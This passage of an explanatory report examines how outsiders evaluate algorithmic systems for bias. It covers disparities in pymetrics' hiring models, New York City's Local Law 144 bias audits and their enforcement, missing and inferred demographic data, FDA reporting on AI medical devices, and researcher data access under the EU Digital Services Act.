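Bana describes this as roughly the pattern in the data, but opposite disparities explain only part of it. After correction, white applicants faced adverse impact at only 4 of 877 positions, and the pooled ratio of 0.90 still shows a disadvantage for Black applicants. Pooling also dilutes a disparity when most positions have little or none. Suppose ten jobs are equally large. Nine have a recommendation rate of 58% for both groups, and the tenth has a rate of 58% for white applicants but 29% for Black applicants.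 The tenth job's impact ratio is 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 0.95.

The ratios calculated separately for each position averaged 0.839 for Black applicants, lower than the pooled 0.90. Chance may account for some of this difference, because the researchers compared every group at each position with whichever group did best, and a small group can come first by luck. The correction for multiple tests does not fully remove this effect. Even so, a pooled ratio cannot show that every position is fair, yet New York's bias audit rules allow vendors to pool data from many employers.

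### The same applicant at several employers

The records also showed the combined results for people who applied to several employers, which neither a single employer nor an outside tester could normally see. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% (0.418⁴) would have received none. Bommasani and colleagues found that people were rejected for every position more often than independent decisions would produce, at each number of applications they examined.

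One reason is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's gameplay data for 330 days, so different models score the same performance. In addition, 42 models screened applicants for positions at more than one company. The researchers compared these results with an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, rejections followed the pattern expected if the firms had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted calls from employers, not software recommendations.

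Pymetrics also ran a sample of past applicants through 495 of its models at the researchers' request. Each of the 939 people with usable results received recommendations from at least 52 models. Someone turned down everywhere they applied might therefore have succeeded elsewhere. However, the researchers had no independent measure of anyone's ability, so they could not tell whether the repeated rejections were mistakes.

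### Terms of access and missing causes

Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could not veto the findings. It could review a draft for 30 days and require the removal of information it had marked as confidential. It could also ask for up to 30 more days to file patent applications. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problems and have the paper record its efforts. The researchers had a contract with the company but were not its hired auditors, so their study falls between a second-party and a third-party audit.

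The agreement also required the researchers to keep confidential information secret for five years after it ended and barred them from passing the data to anyone else without permission. Either side could end the agreement on 30 days' notice, so pymetrics could have cut off access even though it could not block publication. Access ended on December 31, 2025, and the university had to delete the data within 24 hours. By the time the researchers presented their findings in June 2026, they could no longer use the data to answer new questions. The paper names none of the 156 employers, so rejected applicants cannot tell whether they applied to one of the flagged positions.

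About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it. The researchers did not have applicants' names and did not try to infer race. They expect that they undercounted the affected positions and applicants, because many positions had too few people with a recorded race to test. But the ratio at any one position could be too high or too low if the people who disclosed their race differed from those who did not. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, so a position that failed the US test did not necessarily fall under US law.

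The researchers do not know what caused the disparities. Dan Jurafsky, one of them, told Stanford University that they do not yet understand which kinds of algorithms affect groups differently. In the interview with Smith, Bana guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. Bana also suggested that the employees on whom pymetrics trains its models may not be diverse. The first explanation points to changing the games, and the second to training the models on different employees.

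Pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from each model before use, and the earlier audit it paid for found safeguards against adverse impact in the seven models examined. Those safeguards could fail if the applicants for a job differ from the people pymetrics used to test the model. An evaluator would need the development records for individual models to check this, and Bommasani and colleagues did not have them. They also lacked records of who was hired and how well those people performed, so they could not calculate error rates or determine whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers equally well. Obermeyer and colleagues had far fewer records, but theirs included the prediction target and real outcomes.

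### Working with a platform on its own data

Meta's research partnership on the 2020 US election involved outside academics much earlier in the process. The academics, led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, designed studies of Facebook and Instagram with Meta's researchers. They published their analysis plans in advance and had the final say over the papers' content. But only Meta's employees could handle the raw user data, whereas pymetrics had given its records to outside researchers.

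Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission* (2023), Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that the partnership should not be a model for future work. Meta's employees knew what data the company held and how its systems worked, while the academics could not ask for data they did not know existed. Meta could therefore influence which questions the project studied without interfering with the results.

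In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues replaced some consenting users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months from late September 2020. These users saw more material from untrustworthy sources than users who kept the algorithm, but the change had no detectable effect on political polarisation.

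In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had changed the algorithm partway through the experiment. The company introduced 63 emergency measures around the November election, some of them intended to reduce the spread of misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues estimated that misinformation's share of views in users' feeds fell by at least 24%. The comparison group was therefore using an unusually strict version of Facebook's algorithm for much of the experiment.

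The experiment still shows how the two feeds compared during those months. The dispute is about whether the result also holds for the algorithm Facebook uses at other times. Random assignment cannot resolve this, because the emergency measures were part of the feed under study. An evaluator would need either a full log of the changes and their dates from Meta, or Meta's cooperation to repeat the experiment after the measures ended.

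### Which records become available

One vendor's records cannot provide an estimate for the whole industry, and pymetrics may not be typical of hiring vendors. It had already published research on its own models and paid for an outside audit, and Bana told Smith that the team had expected its algorithms to be an example of best practice. If vendors confident in their products are more willing to share data, the disparities at other vendors could be larger. But pymetrics screens people with games, and software that reads CVs could produce larger or smaller disparities for unrelated reasons.

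The developers had less control over the other cases. A hospital supplied the data on the health-risk algorithm, Michigan's researchers used their own hospital's charts, and ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores under Florida law. These sources have their own selection effects, since academic hospitals employ researchers who can do this work, and ProPublica chose a county whose records it could get. Obermeyer and colleagues also caution that the health-risk algorithm's manufacturer may have been unusually willing to help fix the problem. When Scientific American asked eight large health insurers and two major hospitals about the findings, all declined to comment.

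Publishing unfavourable results may make companies less willing to share data. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their paper will discourage vendors from sharing their data and from collecting demographic data at all. A vendor that stopped asking applicants about race would make the position-by-position test impossible, even if it still shared everything else.

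## Published bias audits and missing demographic data

Bommasani and colleagues could study hiring software only because a vendor agreed to share its records. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing on July 5, 2023, instead requires employers to publish the results of bias audits. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers who have collected these audits could learn little from them about how the tools treat applicants, partly because employers often do not know an applicant's race or sex.

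### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer is responsible for the audit, although most employers lease their tools from vendors. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the vendor is not responsible. A vendor may still arrange an audit for its customers to use.

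The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor chooses and hires the auditor, so these are second-party audits.

The city's rules require an audit only if the employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If a tool's score carries 40% of the weight in a decision and an interview carries 60%, the tool needs no audit. If the employer replaces the interview with two shorter ones worth 30% each, the score becomes the heaviest criterion and the tool needs an audit.

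The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The employer must post these figures on its website, along with the number of applicants in each group, the number whose group is unknown, the source of the data and the date it began using the tool.

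New York City's Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection tells employers that the law does not require them to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Auditors do not have to examine age, disability or error rates, or explain a disparity. Employers do not have to send their audits to the city, which keeps no public collection of them. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

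The city's rules include an invented example of a compliant audit, with 2,571 applicants of known sex and race. Only one of its 23 impact ratios is below 0.8. That ratio is 0.789, for Native American women, 7 of whom advanced out of 17. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as Native American women do in this example. The auditor would have to justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

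### Searching for the audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and check the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These low figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use automated tools, or may have decided that its tool carries too little weight to count. It may also have sent its notices by email, posted its audit somewhere obscure, or chosen to withhold the results. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, so a researcher can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

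In a longer search, reported in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick and colleagues from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of position as one audit. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Such software often includes automated screening, but not always of the kind the law covers.

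Some audits disappeared during the search because employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers began saving permanent copies. They had to drop one report because its owner removed it before they could check their data against it. Of the 25 reports they found from 2023, only 13 had a counterpart from 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year while a tool is in use.

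### What the audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that nearly all their audits reported ratios above 0.8, and 96% of the individual ratios in their sample were above that level. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 23 ratios, as in the city's example, and each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one being below 0.8 would be 61%.

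The 53% figure therefore does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. Some of the low ratios probably come from small groups, where a few decisions make a large difference. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern in which group did worse.

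The true number of low ratios could also be higher, because employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. The published ratios are not always comparable, because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing the comparison group. Each ratio is supposed to compare a group with the most selected group, so by definition it cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of audits reported at least one that did.

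The law allows an auditor to combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer that has used the tool before must contribute its own records, but a new user can rely entirely on other companies' data. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data behind an audit came from the employer that posted it. Audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for HireVue tools appeared to include results from the same analyses. Separating pymetrics' data by position revealed disparities that its pooled figures had hidden. Readers of these audits cannot separate the data that way, and in 62% of the audits the researchers could not identify the job.

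An auditor who considers the real records insufficient for a "statistically significant" audit may use test data instead. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used real records, and the source of the data in the other 9% was unclear. In one audit, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, every group had exactly the same selection rate. Neither result necessarily reflects how the tool treats real people. One audit based only on test data included a colour-coded dashboard on which every result was green.

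DCWP sets no standards for test data and lets employers use it when they have too few records, including when they do not collect demographic data. An employer can therefore avoid asking applicants about race and sex and still meet the audit requirement with data on invented applicants.

The scoring rate can also hide disparities, because few employers set their cut-off at the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio at the real cut-off is 5/15, or 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores and explain which thresholds employers use.

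### Enforcement

DCWP depends mainly on complaints to find violations. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's then head told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, that it had received no new resources when the law passed, and that it had not received a significant number of complaints. But applicants can seldom complain about a tool they do not know about, and an employer that ignores the law does not tell them it uses one. They also cannot see how much weight the employer gives to a score.

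The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, 75% of which never reached DCWP.

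Timko and Schmidt add details from the Comptroller's report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts many of these bias audits and so has an interest in how strictly the city enforces the law. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. One test caller to the complaint line was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. DCWP took its list of 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the ACLU, so its review covered only employers that outside researchers had already found to have published something.

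Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller's staff concluded that the agency may do so but rarely does. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track complaints properly and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

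The city has since given AI more attention. Hoodline (2026) reported in May on a City Council bill that would create an AI oversight office within DCWP to handle complaints. *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that DCWP's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, had emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies in November that the agency had more money, more staff and a new research division, and advised them to list their automated hiring tools.

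Stronger enforcement could increase the number of audits and remove some of the worst ones. The audits would not become more informative unless the city also changed the rules on pooling, test data and unknown applicants. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the agency's web page on the law, still refers employers to the original law, rule and guidance.

### How much missing data can hide

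Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% reported missing race or sex data for some applicants. In several, far more applicants had missing data than complete data. Auditors calculate the impact ratios without the applicants whose data is missing, though they must state how many they left out.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the missing applicants could change each result. For a group a, let a_app be the number of known applicants, a_sel the number of those selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The group's true selection rate, SR, then satisfies

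a_sel / (a_app + x) ≤ SR ≤ (a_sel + x) / (a_app + x)

Both bounds count every applicant whose demographic data is missing as a member of the group. The lower bound is the group's selection rate if the tool rejected all of these applicants, and the upper bound is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each bound by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

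Suppose an audit lists 100 women, of whom 40 advanced, and 50 applicants of unknown sex. If men, the top group, have a selection rate of 0.5, the published impact ratio for women would be 0.8, exactly at the four-fifths threshold. But if all 50 unknown applicants were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 0.27 (40/150), if none of the 50 advanced, to 0.60 (90/150), if all of them did. Their impact ratio could therefore be as low as 0.53, a severe disadvantage, or as high as 1.2, which would make women the most selected group.

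In the city's example of a compliant audit, 170 of 390 Black applicants advanced, and their impact ratio was 0.84. The audit left out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If race was missing for all 250 and all of them were Black, the same calculation would give a ratio between 0.51, if none of them advanced, and 1.27, if all of them did.

These bounds describe a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, let alone to have all had the same result. The worst cases for women and men also cannot both occur, since one counts all the missing applicants as women and the other counts them all as men. Across the published audits, 70% of impact ratios had a lower bound under 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. That assumption may be wrong too, since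 people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race.

The lower bound is slightly above the lowest possible ratio because the formula holds the top group's rate fixed. If the example also included 100 known men, and the unknown applicants were 38 rejected women and 12 selected men, the women's impact ratio would be 0.52 instead of 0.53.

An auditor can easily narrow the range, because the employer knows how many of the applicants of unknown sex advanced. Suppose 20 of the 50 did. The women's rate is lowest if only the 30 rejected applicants in this group were women, which gives 40/130 and a ratio of 0.62. It is highest if only the 20 who advanced were women, which gives 60/120 and a ratio of 1. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing selection rates for applicants of unknown race or sex, which Local Law 144 does not require.

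### Why employers and lenders lack the data

In hiring, demographic data usually comes from a voluntary form. Some applicants skip it because they do not trust the employer with the answer or because none of the categories fits them. Others never receive one because employers decide whether to ask for this data, as pymetrics' clients did.

Companies may also prefer not to know whether their hiring tools produce disparities. An employer that publishes an audit with a low impact ratio gives potential plaintiffs evidence, and Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered a safe harbour for audits done under a local law. They put the maximum fine for ignoring Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day) and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns employers that they may be liable for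 an AI tool's discriminatory impact even if they adopted it to make decisions more consistent. Without demographic data, an employer may never learn of a disparity that is affecting its applicants.

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask credit applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex. The aim is to stop lenders from using the answers. Lenders may ask in order to test their own compliance, and mortgage lenders must record these traits so that regulators can look for discrimination. An evaluator can therefore compare mortgage approvals by race but usually has no record of race for people who apply for a car loan or a credit card.

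European law protects data about some traits more strictly than others. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, or data about health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, but European regulators doubt that job applicants can consent freely to a request from a possible employer. Article 9 does not cover sex or age, so comparing men with women is legally easier than comparing ethnic groups.

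Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act adds an exception that allows providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to process these sensitive data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, document why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

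In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving this exception to a new Article 4a and extending it beyond providers of high-risk systems. It would then cover companies that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. The Commission also proposed replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary".

The exception does little for external evaluators. One condition is that the provider must not pass the sensitive data to other parties or let them access it. A provider could use the exception to test its own hiring tool for ethnic bias, but could not rely on it to give a university the records needed to check the result.

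### Inferring race from names and addresses

When race is missing, an evaluator can estimate it from recorded features. The most common method in US lending research, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with their address. Census figures show how people with each surname describe their race and where people of each race live. The method multiplies the two:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

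Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. One of them lives in an area with 0.02% of the country's Black residents and 0.005% of its white residents. A Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live there, so the estimated probability that this person is Black rises from 50% to 80%. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race.

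An evaluator can then assign each person to a group if the probability passes a threshold, or count them fractionally, such as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. Researchers can measure the errors of both approaches on mortgage records, which include the borrower's stated race. A 2014 study by the consultancy Charles River Associates for the American Financial Services Association found that an 80% threshold correctly identified fewer than a quarter of Black borrowers. The association represents lenders, and regulators were using the method to accuse lenders of discrimination, so it had a reason to publicise the errors. But the result is plausible, because Black and white Americans share many surnames. The method therefore often has to rely on the address, and it misses Black people who live in mixed or mostly white areas.

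Such errors can make a disparity look larger or smaller. For example, suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants come from two areas. North has 80 of the Black applicants and 20 of the white ones, and South has the other 20 Black and 80 white applicants. An evaluator who knows only each applicant's area can label everyone in North as Black and everyone in South as white, or can count each person in North as 0.8 Black and each person in South as 0.2 Black.

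| How the tool behaves | True gap between white and Black selection rates | Gap with labels | Gap with fractional counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects 50% of white and 40% of Black applicants in both areas | 10 points | 6 points | 3.6 points |
| Selects 50% of everyone in South and 40% of everyone in North | 6 points | 10 points | 6 points |

Both methods understate the gap if the tool treats people differently by race within each area, because they average Black and white neighbours together. If the tool treats people differently only by area, fractional counts give the exact gap, but labels overstate it because they assign every applicant in the less favoured area to the Black group, when a fifth of the Black applicants live in the other area.

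*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), by Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues, analyses these errors in general and tests the analysis on mortgage applications, using location as the proxy. Labels generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold, while fractional counts tended to understate it. Reporting both may therefore give an evaluator a rough range, but the table's first row shows that the true disparity can fall outside it. Checking whether it does would require a sample of applicants whose race is known.

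DCWP says that New York's rules do not allow an auditor to use inferred demographic data in a bias audit. This keeps classification errors out of the published ratios, but the auditor must then leave out applicants of unknown race or, if too few records remain, use other employers' data or test data. An estimate with a known error rate might well be more informative than random scores. Outsiders also need names and addresses to make such an estimate.

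### Medical devices

Hospitals routinely record patients' sex and age, and often their race, but the makers of AI medical devices rarely publish results for each group. Outside researchers depend heavily on the evidence summaries that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) releases when it clears a device.

Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the summaries for 692 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not give their ages. Demographic figures alone also do not show how well a device worked for each group. If a summary states only that 10% of the patients were Black, a reader cannot tell whether the device missed illnesses more often in them than in other patients.

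A 2025 review by Windecker and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* covered 903 devices and found clinical performance studies for 505 of them. Of those 505, 145 (28.7%) had sex-specific data and 117 (23.2%) addressed age groups, or about 16% and 13% of all 903 devices. The two reviews measured different things, so the higher percentages in the second do not show that reporting improved.

A missing demographic breakdown does not mean that a device works badly for some patients, or that its maker never checked, since companies may have given the FDA analyses that the summaries omit. But a hospital choosing between two devices cannot use results it has not seen. It can test a device on its own patients, as the University of Michigan's researchers did with the sepsis model, though usually only after buying it.

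### The privacy case against collection

Some people object to collecting more demographic data, even to detect bias. Records of race, religion or disability can leak, and an organisation that collects them for an audit can later use them for something else. Records collected for other purposes have been used to persecute people. In 1942 the US Census Bureau supplied data on where Japanese Americans lived, which the army used when it forced them into camps. In the occupied Netherlands, the Germans used population registers that included religion to help find Jews.

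Collecting demographic data also carries more ordinary risks. A recruiter who can see an applicant's race can discriminate because of it. People filling in a form may also have to choose categories they reject, or feel pressure to disclose a disability or sexual orientation they have kept private at work.

The usual reply is that leaving a trait out of the records does not keep it out of the decisions. One health-risk algorithm ignored race but was still biased, and Obermeyer and colleagues could show this only because the hospital had recorded patients' race. Bogen and colleagues, quoted by Gerchick and colleagues, write that "organizations cannot address demographic disparities that they cannot see." Withholding the data also protects privacy less than it seems to, because a company with names and addresses can guess many people's race.

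This reply makes a persuasive case for measurement but does not address the worry about misuse. Much of that worry depends on who holds the records. An employer can keep demographic answers away from recruiters and use them only for audits. Or a separate body could hold the answers, match them to the tool's decisions and release only totals for each group, with added noise where groups are small. Applicants might be more willing to answer if the employer never saw their individual answers.

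Separate custody also has drawbacks. Someone must pay the custodian and protect its database, which would attract attackers because it would cover many employers. Evaluators would still lack the individual records they need to trace a disparity's cause. In Europe, a provider relying on the AI Act's exception could not give its sensitive data to the custodian, which would have to collect the answers from applicants itself and have its own legal basis under the GDPR.

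## Legal rights to data and how requests have fared

New York's audit law requires employers to publish only summary figures. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further by giving researchers a right to the underlying data of the largest online services. *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes this as the first time a major industry has had a legal duty to share data with independent researchers. By May 2026 researchers had used Article 40 to obtain some public data but no internal data.

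### Two routes to the data

Article 40 covers "very large" online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The designated services include Facebook, TikTok, X, LinkedIn, Amazon and Google Search. The research must concern "systemic risks", a broad term covering illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children or fundamental rights. Those rights include non-discrimination, so a study of skewed job advertising on Facebook or LinkedIn should qualify.

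The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), from a research body within the Commission, set out two routes:

| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Internal data (paragraph 4) |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can request | Material that anyone can see on the service, such as posts and product listings | Data that only the company holds, such as what users saw in their feeds |
| Who can apply | Researchers without commercial interests, including those at non-profits | Researchers at universities and other research organisations, after vetting |
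| Who decides | The company | The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for the regulator's decision, which it can extend |

Internal data could help researchers find the causes of disparities as well as measure them. The *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, gives examples such as logs of changes to moderation systems and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. Critics of Meta's 2020 election study needed such a log to know which version of the algorithm the study had tested.

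Companies should also publish catalogues of their data so that researchers know what to request. Klinger and colleagues found that few companies had published anything informative. They cite Meta's catalogue as a bad example and the pornography site XNXX's as a good but incomplete one.

### How vetting works

Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since late October 2025, when a delegated act with the detailed rules took effect. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. Applicants must:

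1. belong to a research organisation;
2. be independent of commercial interests;
3. disclose their funding;
4. be able to keep the data secure and confidential;
5. show that the data and the time frames they request are necessary and proportionate;
6. study systemic risks in the EU or the company's measures against them;
7. commit to publishing their results free of charge.

The first condition probably excludes most journalists. A newsroom like ProPublica exists to report news, so it would have trouble qualifying as a research organisation.

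Applicants can send a request to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the company has its EU base. In either case, the company's regulator makes the decision, and the applicant's regulator can only offer an opinion. As of September 2025, 15 of the 25 designated services had their base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, does most of the work.

If the regulator approves an application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how the researchers will access it. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* (Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux, 2025) explains that the company then has 15 days to respond. It can ask for changes if it does not have the data or the data is confidential, but it must propose an alternative. The regulator has another 15 days to accept or reject the proposal. The company may also ask for mediation, but the regulator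 can decline and is not bound by the outcome.

An application that uses all eighty working days allowed takes 16 weeks, not counting extensions, mediation and the time the company needs to deliver the data.

### Requests for public data

Klinger and colleagues report that TikTok accepted 34% of applications for public data in the second half of 2024, and YouTube accepted 33%. In the first half of 2025, the rates rose to 76% and 61%. The companies disclosed these figures themselves and did not give common reasons for rejection, so it is unclear whether they had become more generous or the applications had improved.

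Companies may accept an application and still not provide all the data requested. Between March and May 2025, Coimisiún na Meán surveyed 116 researchers, 27 of whom had used a company's own access programme. Two of them had received all the data they requested, 16 had received part of it and nine had received none. The regulator recruited respondents through research networks and does not present the survey as a formal study, so these proportions are only a rough guide.

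Researchers who reported their experiences to a tracking project waited an average of 69 days for a decision from X (17 applications), 32 days from TikTok (13) and 13 days from YouTube (3). A short election campaign could end before X decided on an application to study it.

Researchers have no quick remedy when a company refuses their request for data. Coimisiún na Meán cannot request public data on their behalf. The Commission accepts complaints, but uses them to decide whether a company is breaking the law systematically and does not rule on individual cases. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a summary updated in October 2026, notes that case law had not yet settled whether individuals, which would include researchers, can sue a platform for breaching the DSA.

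### The decision against X

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA. It fined X €120 million for giving researchers insufficient access to public data, using misleading "verified" checkmarks and keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements. The Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee later released a copy of the decision and presented it as a secret censorship ruling.

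According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the Commission found that X had set restrictive eligibility rules, reviewed applications slowly with too few staff, and imposed tight quotas on data. It also found that X had blocked researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping. Halil and colleagues cite a price of about $42,000 a month for X's enterprise tier, which offers access outside the researcher programme.

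The Commission decided that platforms may not use prices to restrict research, reject researchers because of their affiliation or location, or ban scraping through their contract terms. It also rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risk". X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a plan to fix the problems.

The part about scraping may matter most to external evaluators, because researchers who can scrape do not have to wait for a company to approve an application. It also weakens the breach-of-contract claims that platforms, including X, have brought against researchers. But it protects only research that meets the conditions of Article 40, so it would not help someone scraping a job board that the Commission has not designated.

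Enforcement was slow. The Commission fined X 17 months after announcing its preliminary findings in July 2024. The Commission has also taken up the same issue with other companies. AliExpress made binding commitments on researchers' access in June 2025, and the Commission preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach in October 2025. Complaints about X continued after the fine. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, says that X blocked its research on AI-generated sexual images.

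### Requests for internal data

Between March and June 2024, before the detailed rules existed, Halil and colleagues tried the internal route. They asked the regulator in each of the 27 member states for data on how platforms moderate illegal content. Six requests concerned a platform based in the regulator's own country, such as YouTube in Ireland or Zalando in Germany. The other 21 concerned Wikipedia, which had no EU base at the time, so any regulator could handle a request about it.

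None of the 27 requests produced meaningful data. Regulators repeatedly delayed the process, and one declared a request inadmissible because it was not in the national language. The delegated act was still more than a year away, so the experiment mainly shows that regulators were not ready to apply a right that already existed in law.

The detailed rules did not make the process easy. Goanta and Iamnitchi's *If at first you don't succeed* describes how their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer applied as soon as the portal opened. The team wanted to study how paid influencers and livestreams had promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested public posts that TikTok's research tool did not reliably provide, along with internal data such as reported content and moderation guidelines.

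The team applied through the Dutch regulator, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026. It had failed five of the seven conditions:

- The team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers, although they worked full time at two universities. Their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator.
- They had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests.
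- They had not shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
- They had not justified the data and time frames they requested.
- They had not explained how they would publish their results while protecting personal data.

TikTok played no part in this decision because the application never led to a request to the company. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame their own preparation. They had written the application like a research grant proposal, but the regulator needed one that could withstand a challenge in court. The regulators had also published little guidance when the team applied. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the process, so less experienced applicants may well find it harder.

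Researchers have submitted far fewer applications than the Irish survey suggested, in which 103 respondents planned to submit 602 within a year, 448 of them in the first six months. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) cites a Commission official who said that no researcher had yet obtained access. An application submitted on the first day could have passed through every stage by late March if the regulator had approved it and nobody had extended a deadline.

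The survey suggests some reasons for the shortfall. Asked what might prevent them from applying, 58% of respondents named funding, 47% the application process, 45% the compliance requirements, and 43% fear of legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying these companies. Klinger and colleagues point out that researchers must have funding before they apply for data, but funders often want to know that the data will be available before they pay.

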